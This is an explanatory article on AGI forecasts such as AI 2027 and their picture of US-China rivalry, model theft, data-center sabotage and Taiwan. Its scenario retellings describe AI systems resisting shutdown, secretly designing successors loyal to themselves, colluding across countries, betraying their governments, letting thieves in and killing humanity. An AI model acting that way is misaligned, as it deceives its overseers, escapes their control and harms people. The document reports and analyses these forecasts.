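# War over Taiwan, sabotage of data centers and military escalation in forecasts of AGI by the late 2020s

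## Why do forecasts of early AGI involve Taiwan, data centers and war?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work dominates this subject, uses the term only for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who requires only the competence of an ordinary office worker will predict an earlier date. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

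Some forecasters expect AGI before 2030 and superintelligence soon after, and a few have written dated scenarios of how that might happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best known. It begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that do tasks such as ordering food. By mid-2026, Chinese officials in the story are considering a blockade of Taiwan. The story escalates this way because of its assumptions about how AI improves and because of where the world's AI hardware is located.

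### Compute, weights and the lead

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over data, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Compute means the AI chips available to a company or country and the amount of calculation they can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The leading American company in their story, the fictional OpenBrain, is building data centers that could train a model with 10^28 FLOP, five hundred times as much.

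Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights. Whoever copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. In the fuller web edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the weights take up several terabytes, which would fit on a few consumer hard drives. Theft plays a large part in these forecasts because a spy could carry away a model that took years of spending to produce.

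An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* focuses on a software-driven version, in which capabilities improve vastly over months or years, mainly because developers use their compute more efficiently and only secondarily because they add more. The group expresses the effect as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic research. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress in one week. With a multiplier of 100, five to ten years of research takes 18 to 37 days, after which diminishing returns and hard limits end the rapid progress. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the group estimates account for about half of current AI progress, with the other half coming from more compute.

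A project's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its rival in AI capability. In an ordinary industry, being six months behind is a commercial problem. If AI research had sped up tenfold, six months would equal five years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace, and a government on the losing side might conclude that this was its last chance to interfere. It could be wrong, because if progress runs into limits quickly, the follower reaches the same limits a little later and most of the lead disappears. But the government would have to decide whether to act before it knew if that would happen.

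*AI 2027* guessed that the real gap between the United States and China was about six months as of mid-2026. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found a gap of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests.

### Where the chips are

The most advanced AI runs in a small number of very large data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of servers with their own large power supply. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei has built a prominent Chinese data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI.

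Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share doesn't measure how easy the hardware is to hit, because one company can spread its hardware across many sites. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's "datacenter" is a network of campuses across the United States, connected by fiber cables that let them work almost as if they were next to each other.

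Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a single Taiwanese company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the majority of the chips in AI data centers. TSMC is a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips for other firms. One of its customers is Nvidia, which owns no chip factories but whose designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Taiwan lies about a hundred miles off the Chinese coast. Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, and China's leaders have never ruled out taking it by force. Losing TSMC's factories would hurt AI projects on both sides of the Pacific, including China's.

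The United States also holds far more compute than China. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, because it counts the chips that Chinese companies own rather than the chips located in China. Both numbers are uncertain because smugglers moved the equivalent of somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick) into China through 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute. *AI 2027* put China's share at 12% in mid-2026, and its own review that August still considered the figure reasonable.

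The early date matters as much as the geography. Chip factories take years to build, so if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, compute will be distributed more or less as it is now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. A Chinese government that expected AGI that soon could not hope to build more compute than the United States in time. It could try to steal the leading American model, slow American development, or put pressure on Taiwan, which makes the chips American developers use. An American government with the same belief would worry about those three things. Much of this reasoning would not apply to AGI in the 2040s, since nobody knows where the chips will come from by then.

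### What a scenario is, and how *AI 2027* came about

A scenario of this kind is a dated, step-by-step story that shows one possible future in detail. A probability forecast gives the chance that something happens by various dates, such as 2028 or 2035. A scenario is not a probability forecast, though people often treat it as one, and a detailed story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the previous one has happened. The chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

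In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described a trade-off: vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through the details produces specific hypotheses, which can be useful even when a given one is unlikely. He and his co-authors compare the exercise to U.S. military war games about Taiwan, which officers run without expecting a war to unfold exactly as gamed.

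*AI 2027* appeared on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose shorter 2021 scenario had held up unusually well. Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing degrees in computer science at Harvard. Starting from the present, they wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again more than once. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material for readability.

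The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies and react to one another's moves, and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical AI work. The first ending was a bad one, in which the race continues. The second, in which the leading project slows down, was added to give a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

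All this makes *AI 2027* a careful piece of work, but it doesn't make the later chapters reliable. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its account of events through 2026 is much better grounded than what follows. In its story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task during 2027, but *AI 2027* allows that this could happen up to five times slower or faster.

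### What the authors think now

The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers. The year 2027 was the forecasters' mode, meaning the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates with half the probability before and half after, were later. The mode can be much earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and smaller chances in each year after that, has 2027 as the mode and may well have a median in the 2030s. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the others' medians were later. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

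Since then the forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when the scenario came out and 2035 by January 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

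In August 2026 the group judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in its story. It thought its early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate. But it conceded that, as far as it could tell, the Chinese leadership had not merged the country's AI companies into one national effort, as it does in the next chapter, "China Wakes Up". The group's members say they are not China experts. Their success at extrapolating software trends is little evidence that they can predict what the Chinese leadership will do, which matters for any forecast of war.

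In the newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to what the group means by AGI, will arrive before 2028.

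These figures are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development in any substantial way. That is a sensible way to forecast a technology, but it excludes sabotage and blockades, so the figures are estimates of when AGI would arrive if the conflicts in the stories never interrupted the work.

The main reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up development 1.7-fold, which put progress five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Under the most aggressive version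 of their forecasting model, which was less than three months old, that result had a probability below 4%.

A surprise that large is a reason to revise a forecast. It also shows how much the new dates depend on one measurement, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

Others drew milder conclusions from the same autumn's developments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam is more skeptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that standard tests favor tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He also cites OpenAI's figures on its own internal work, in which the length of real research tasks that its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly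 between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict.

One of the slower forecasts is Lifland's median of 2035 from the start of the year. Some of that caution remained in August, when Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, gave a one-in-five chance that even the automated coder would come after January 2035. If his and Lifland's earlier forecasts were right, most of the 2020s would pass without AGI, and governments would have years to move factories and negotiate.

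### The disagreement

Analysts who take the early dates seriously disagree about what the vulnerability of this hardware leads to. Many fear sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to a rival's AI project, whether hidden or open. A government that is falling behind might attack a training run or a data center, believing the attack was limited. The victim might retaliate, and two nuclear powers could end up at war over Taiwan or the data centers themselves. Supporters of a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that the same vulnerability can prevent conflict. If each side can wreck the other's bid for dominance, they say, neither gains much by racing for it, and the threat of sabotage keeps the peace without anyone having to carry it out. MAIM fails if an attack would delay the target by only a few weeks, but the danger of escalation would remain, since a botched attack on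 a country's most valuable laboratory could provoke its government about as much as a successful one.

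## What happens between the United States and China in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* includes most of the steps that analysts fear could lead to war. China steals a model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, the Pentagon plans strikes on data centers, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should slow down. Nobody invades Taiwan or bombs a data center in either ending.

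### The theft and the failed retaliation

In the story, China is short of chips in mid-2026. Its own factories are about three years behind the best Taiwanese ones, so it also relies on smuggling and older imports. Its leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, who heads the Chinese Communist Party, has long preferred manufacturing to software, but party hawks convince him that he can no longer ignore AGI, and he starts to nationalize AI research. At first the companies only exchange ideas. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide work between their data centers, and over the following months their best researchers join one group led by DeepCent.

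The Chinese government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center and highly secure housing for the researchers. The DeepCent group now uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to Tianwan. The site has enough power for the largest single cluster of AI chips in the world, but China needs at least another year to get the chips. Some party members discuss extreme ways to cancel out the West's advantage in chips, including a blockade or full invasion of Taiwan.

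China's leadership decides to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Chinese intelligence thinks it may only be able to do this once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. Stealing early would get China a weak model, but the spies may not get in at all if they wait too long. They wait until February 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of its algorithmic research. Agent-2 is also nearly as good as the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, so the Pentagon regards it as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. China copies the weights just after the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract. OpenBrain detects the transfer but doesn't stop it. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late.

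In AI 2027, the evidence points plainly to a government, so the problem of attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) doesn't arise. The US President authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then Tianwan holds 40% of China's AI compute, equivalent to two million H100s, and its operators have air-gapped it (closed its connections to outside networks) and walled off parts of the project from one another.

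Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, explains why China was ready. He expects American companies to tighten their security in 2026 to protect their lead, and the Chinese government to do the same because it fears American sabotage. A single site under state control is also easier to close off than the many campuses that American companies use. He forecasts that China will be the first to protect its weights against a top-priority operation by a leading state, with a budget of up to a billion dollars, and that the United States will follow a few months later. The plot depends on the technical assumption that isolation would protect a real training site this well.

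After the failed cyberattacks, both governments reposition military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. This is the only time anyone moves forces in the part of the story shared by both endings. DeepCent gets Agent-2 running and, within about a month, uses it to fix many of the problems caused by training on a mixture of inferior chips.

### Strike plans and a two-month gap

By August 2027, AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, and officials in Washington are asking whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%. China has 10%, and 60% of that is now at Tianwan.

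In AI 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by 10, while OpenBrain's multiplies it by 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so in the two months since then it has done 20 to 50 months' worth of ordinary research. DeepCent would need two to five months to do the same amount at its present speed, and OpenBrain would keep advancing during that time. New American export restrictions will probably widen the gap. China has also lost its last spy inside OpenBrain, so it now has to train its own models.

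Both governments plan for the worst, and the White House prepares options in case America's lead is in danger. The first is to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry, to take data centers from other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. As a final option, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic attacks on Chinese data centers. Diplomats also study an arms-control treaty, since large data centers are hard to hide and past nuclear treaties offer a model, but officials generally prefer to extend the lead.

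In AI 2027, the Chinese discussions are more urgent than the American ones. Even the doves suggest another theft, perhaps by physically getting into an American data center. The hawks want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China would also like a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

In October, a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, Russia, India and Israel join them. A committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials considers whether to stop using Agent-4. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government can sabotage the Chinese project or get a last-minute treaty.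 Both options seem extreme and unlikely, and sabotage would now probably require military strikes. If the hacking in February had worked, the committee could have gained time for safety work without such strikes.

### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests instead of OpenBrain's.

In November, DeepCent is three months behind and the General Secretary is afraid. He understands that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning. The President agrees, and the race continues.

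In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to develop new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means to launch a nuclear first strike. The Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Senior officers, who had been uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop, now give AI a larger role in the military. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI systems direct the construction of factories without the usual bureaucratic delays. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

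By 2029 both sides have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new intercontinental missiles and new interceptors to shoot such missiles down. The AI Futures Project also lists undersea drones that could follow nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, which would threaten a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Other drones on the list could attack data centers and bases from inside the enemy's territory. Nobody uses any of these weapons in the story, and it is far from certain that AI could produce them so quickly.

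The build-up ends when both countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the American and Chinese AI systems have colluded, and Consensus-1 serves them. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By then, it also controls a worldwide robot economy that grew out of the factories the two governments built to arm themselves.

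### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can mostly follow. This slows research, because Safer-1 multiplies its pace by 20, down from 70 with Agent-4. To compensate, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to it. OpenBrain then has half of the world's compute, five times as much as China.

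By December 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has lost its lead, and its AI is about as capable as DeepCent's. The two countries are deadlocked in cyberwarfare. Each hacks and sabotages the other with partial success, which slows research but never destroys a project. The AI Futures Project estimates that American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%, so that three months of work takes four, and that OpenBrain is slowed less. Some of DeepCent's delay comes from repeatedly checking its training data for tampering.

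In AI 2027, China expects the United States to gain an insurmountable lead because of its compute. China, which was already preparing to invade Taiwan, wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two projects, or creating an international regulator. Both countries have worked on technical ways to enforce an agreement, but neither trusts them enough to rule out cheating and neither wants to look weak. They end up doing nothing, except that the United States tightens its export controls and requires location tracking in chips.

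This looks like the most dangerous moment in the scenario. China, the weaker power, fears permanent defeat and is preparing an invasion, and the talks have produced nothing. AI 2027 then moves on to January without explaining why China doesn't attack.

By February 2028, OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, multiplies research speed by 200, and DeepCent's model multiplies it by 150. American sabotage now slows China by 40%, mostly by disrupting the outside supplies Tianwan depends on. Safer-3 gives the President three choices. He can hold back and let China overtake the United States, race until the United States is strong enough to defeat China or subvert it from within, or pursue a compromise. Safer-3 warns that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race. He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it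 does, he can probably make a deal before the war goes nuclear.

Both countries again build robot factories, and the Pentagon gets the first American robots. Most of the robots work in factories or construction, but many are drones and missiles. A summit in June fails. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2, the current Chinese AI, is probably misaligned, and the Chinese suspect a trick.

In July 2028, China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space, as the Americans suspected it would. It and the American AI, Safer-4, agree on a public treaty and a secret bargain, and a jointly designed AI will enforce both. Each country gradually replaces its chips with ones that can run only that AI. The AI Futures Project argues that this would work without trust, because a country that broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips would have to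 fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of the other country's. Tensions ease in August, and the two countries avert war for the time being.

About two years later, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup, which the AI systems on both sides had planned, and the Communist Party loses power. China's leaders had considered going to war to prevent this outcome. If they had foreseen it in December 2027, invading Taiwan might have seemed much less reckless to them.

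### Why there is no war

AI 2027 doesn't include an invasion of Taiwan partly because it was written one period at a time. This method tends to leave out any event that is unlikely in each period, even if it is likely to happen eventually. For example, if the chance of war were 10% in each quarter from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, peace would be the best guess for every one of those ten quarters, but the chance of a war at some point would still be about 65%. AI 2027 says that its writers explored many other branches and aren't particularly attached to this one. So the lack of an invasion in the published story tells readers little about how likely the writers think one is.

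The scenario also keeps China close behind the United States. The stolen model brings DeepCent to within two or three months of OpenBrain, and DeepCent draws level when OpenBrain slows down. A Chinese leader can therefore hope to catch up through another theft or an American mistake. If the theft in February 2027 had failed, China would have been much further behind during the same intelligence explosion, and Chinese hawks would have had a stronger case for blockading Taiwan.

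In the race ending, only ten months pass between the theft and superintelligence. AI compute roughly doubles every year in the story, so stopping the supply of new chips in August 2027 would leave American companies with about a quarter less compute at the end of December than they would otherwise have had, because they would keep the chips they had already installed. An invasion could decide the race only if it came earlier or the race lasted longer. This fits the slowdown ending, where China worries about being outbuilt over a longer period and the story mentions preparations for an invasion.

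The United States does not carry out its strike plan in either ending. In the race ending it stays ahead, so it has no need for the plan. In the slowdown ending it loses ground, but it can more than double OpenBrain's compute by taking over the company's domestic competitors, which is much less dangerous than bombing a site next to a nuclear power plant in nuclear-armed China. The takeover depends on those competitors agreeing, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it would be a huge political and legal nightmare if their chief executives resisted.

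AI 2027 also assumes that AI systems can make peace when people can't. Human diplomacy fails in August, November and December 2027 and again in June 2028, and superintelligent AI systems negotiate both eventual deals with each other. If those systems had arrived a year or two later, or had failed to reach a deal, the two governments would have remained heavily armed and without a treaty.

*AI 2027* doesn't recommend either of its endings. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors called in July 2026 for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would move slowly toward superintelligence instead of racing in secret. The two countries would make this deal much earlier than they do in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how auditors could monitor chip factories and data centers, so that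 the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places it could inspect, and China would have similar assurance about American chips. This would greatly reduce the problem of cheating, which defeats the diplomats in December 2027. The political problem would remain, since in the story neither side wants to be seen giving in.

Other writers think war could come first. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a conflict over Taiwan that starts for ordinary reasons, during which American or Chinese leaders begin to take AGI seriously. Attacks on chip factories and data centers would then be likely. *AI 2027* has no such path, because its leaders learn about AGI in peacetime and have months to get used to the idea. For leaders already at war, bombing a data center would be a much smaller escalation.

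### How the story compares with 2026

So far, only the mid-2026 chapter of the story's US-China plot can be compared with real events, since the theft comes in February 2027. The AI Futures Project's August review found the story close on both the size of the gap and China's share of compute. The absolute amounts are close too. In the story, China has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in mid-2025 and 3 million in mid-2026, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of roughly 2 million at the end of 2025.

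The military plot depends more on how China organizes its AI industry, and the story's predictions about that have been less accurate. Beijing doesn't seem to have merged its AI companies, and no obvious equivalent of Tianwan has appeared. Horinger is tiny next to the largest American data center. The comparison is imperfect because the story's claim about Tianwan in mid-2026 concerns its power supply, with the chips still to come. Outside researchers might also miss a secret project.

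The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a possible world war in which a conflict over Taiwan joins those over Ukraine and Iran. It notes that the war with Iran has already led the United States to move missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf. *AI 2027* mentions a new war in the Middle East only in a footnote, as an example of a crisis that the President might rank above AI. China never has to consider in the story whether American forces are busy elsewhere, though that could affect its decision about Taiwan more than a two-month gap in AI.

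If China hasn't concentrated its compute by early 2027, the American retaliation in AI 2027 could go differently. American hackers would face ordinary company data centers, many of them connected to outside networks, and might do real damage. China would then have to decide how to respond to a successful attack, which neither ending explores. Dispersal would also make a strike, the Pentagon's last resort, less useful, because no single site would hold 60% of China's compute and the strike would have to hit many places at once.

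## What do other AGI scenarios say about sabotage, strikes and Taiwan?

In *AI 2027* the Pentagon plans attacks on data centers but never carries them out. Iran attacks one in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the earlier story whose author worked on it with Kokotajlo and Lifland. It keeps the 2027 dates and makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4, the misaligned AI that OpenBrain switches off in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, resists.

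### An attack on a data center

China starts more than six months behind and steals Agent-2, much as it does in *AI 2027*. In October 2027 it also steals Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work and lets the thieves in. Nobody in America notices. Washington then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and by November China is ahead for the first time.

Agent-4 publishes its own weights on the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States. In a rival offer, Washington sets aside 15% of American AI compute for governments that let its inspectors check their data centers for copies of Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Iran, Brazil and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4.

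Some of these governments hack American AI projects to slow them down. The United States hacks back, but Agent-4 helps its hosts quickly repair the damage. Many of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles, and a few countries threaten to bomb American data centers. On December 4, Iranian drones hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to Elaris Labs, by then the leading American developer. Iran calls this self-defense against the American intelligence explosion and promises more attacks. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

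The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. The US government's AI, Elara-3, advises it to make a deal, on the grounds that Agent-4 and its Chinese ally are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The resulting treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months.

Iran's choice of target helps keep the conflict small, because the data center belongs to an American company but stands in a third country. Iran also has no nuclear weapons in the story. The scenario leaves out a Chinese strike on American soil, which would be much harder to contain.

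Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a third world war. The author says he finds it hard to say whether the treaty would hold or collapse into a world war. He wrote the version in which it holds largely because that version was easier to work out, so his peaceful ending isn't evidence that peace is more likely.

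He also thinks the year matters less than the speed of takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves once AI systems do the research. If takeoff is fast, he expects much the same events in 2030 or 2035.

### An invasion of Taiwan

China invades Taiwan in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an amateur story posted on a forum within days of *AI 2027* in April 2025. A trade war has already cut the United States off from most Taiwanese chips, so Washington has less reason to defend the island and stays out. Desperate for compute, China brings its invasion forward by a year or two, to late 2026. TSMC's engineers then destroy their factory to keep China from getting it.

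Both countries rush to build replacement factories, which will take more than four years. The American president also limits the share of existing chips that OpenBrain may use. AI still improves for a while. Most people come to believe that AGI has arrived, and the best Chinese model becomes slightly better than its developers' best human researcher. But by the end of 2027 progress is becoming very slow, and the author expects an "AI winter", a long period with little progress, during which campaigners might persuade the American and Chinese leaders to agree on a treaty.

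The loss of TSMC ends the race in the forum story only because AI is a weaker researcher there than in *AI 2027*, although the author claims to have kept the technical assumptions and changed only the politics. In the forum story, DeepCent runs thousands of copies of its best model, but the copies think so much alike that they are worth about ten very fast colleagues, and research speeds up threefold. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI speeds up algorithmic research 25-fold by August 2027. DeepCent's researchers in the forum story believe they could still make their AI about a hundred times more efficient. With a 25-fold speedup, they might get much of that gain from the chips they already have, and losing TSMC would do little to stop them.

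The forum post about a world war in 2027 raises the possibility that China takes control of Taiwan, bursts the American AI bubble through economic warfare, and leads the world in AI by 2030 or sooner. In the other amateur account, an invasion of Taiwan stops AI instead.

Readers of the post raised two objections to how such scenarios treat war. One pointed out that a war between the United States and China would also end trade between them, and the resulting economic crisis would hold back AI in both countries. Another wanted the AI Futures Project to redo its compute forecast for a world in which China cuts off the American chip supply and ends up with about as much compute as the United States. Neither country would then have a lead to give up if its AI turned out to be misaligned, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can shut down Agent-4 partly because it is ahead.

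These posts are short, and nobody ran an exercise or commissioned reviews to test them. The "optimistic" story is not the path its author considers most likely. The posts are useful examples of how a war over Taiwan could change the race, but they offer almost no evidence of how likely such a war is.

### A lasting American lead

Other writers describe a future in which the United States takes and keeps the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, expected the government to take charge of the leading American effort, and argued that the United States had to beat China. He also noted that China's military might be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The essay matters here mostly because later writers built on it.

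*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario called the US National Project, based on the ideas of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development. In the scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. To succeed, it must keep its lead, avoid a war, avoid building a misaligned AI, and turn its advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Every step toward a decisive advantage gives other countries more reason to fight.

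Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, is much less alarming about this. It describes two futures, and which one happens depends largely on American chip policy. In the good one, the United States stops chip smuggling and closes other loopholes, such as Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers in Southeast Asia. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones.

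In the bad future, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. They still have access to American chips and use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. China's military hackers get into important infrastructure in most of the world. Neither future includes an invasion, a blockade, or an attack on an AI project. Taiwan appears only in a list of democracies whose companies developed the technology behind advanced chips.

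The omission is odd because the paper treats compute as what decides the contest, and the American lead in compute depends on factories that China could blockade or destroy.

Anthropic expects a large American lead to deter aggression and give Washington more influence over Beijing. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, China's leaders consider war because they expect the United States to gain such a lead. Anthropic describes the competition as ongoing, with no finish line. That gives China's leaders some reason to stay calm, because a government that expects later chances to compete has less reason to risk a war. But Anthropic also writes that an advantage in compute compounds as AI takes over AI research, and that the chance to secure a lead may not last. A Chinese official could read those passages as a warning that China's own chance to act is running out. Anthropic also believes that a new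 capability in targeting or drone swarms could reach the battlefield in weeks, which would make waiting harder for China.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would weaken its Chinese competitors. ChinAI's newsletter post *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma that rests on unquestioned beliefs and ignores contrary evidence. This criticism is too strong on one point, because Anthropic does address the objection that export controls will push China to make its own chips. It answers that Huawei's output will remain a small fraction of Nvidia's through 2027. It doesn't address the objection that the controls could make war more likely.

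### Rivalry without a winner

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight short scenarios from RAND, an American research organization that advises governments. The team revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The scenarios differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI and in who gains from it. The team chose them for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and states that none is a prediction.

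In the scenario called "Cold War 2", the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, although each tries to keep research and resources from the other. They compete for influence, with tensions over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Both deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines, as well as AI tools for cyberwarfare. The main fear is that a miscalculation involving these machines starts a war that neither government wanted. Taiwan is dangerous in this scenario because the two militaries meet there, and its chip factories play no part.

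In "The New '90s", the American government directly controls AGI development and America's rivals are more than a year behind. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan and to Anthropic's good future. Pavel and colleagues list the scenario's assumptions, including that America's adversaries have become too weak to challenge it. Anthropic's good future depends on the same assumption, which Anthropic doesn't state.

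"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident that frightens governments into a treaty limiting AGI. The United States and China both sign it, and both secretly continue their work on AGI. Inspection is patchy, so each has to look for indirect signs of cheating, such as a sudden burst of scientific discoveries. The arrangement is stable for now but could end in mutual destruction. The treaties in the AI Futures Project's stories, by contrast, hold because very capable AI systems design the enforcement. Without those systems, governments might end up with an arrangement more like the one in "The Corked Bottle".

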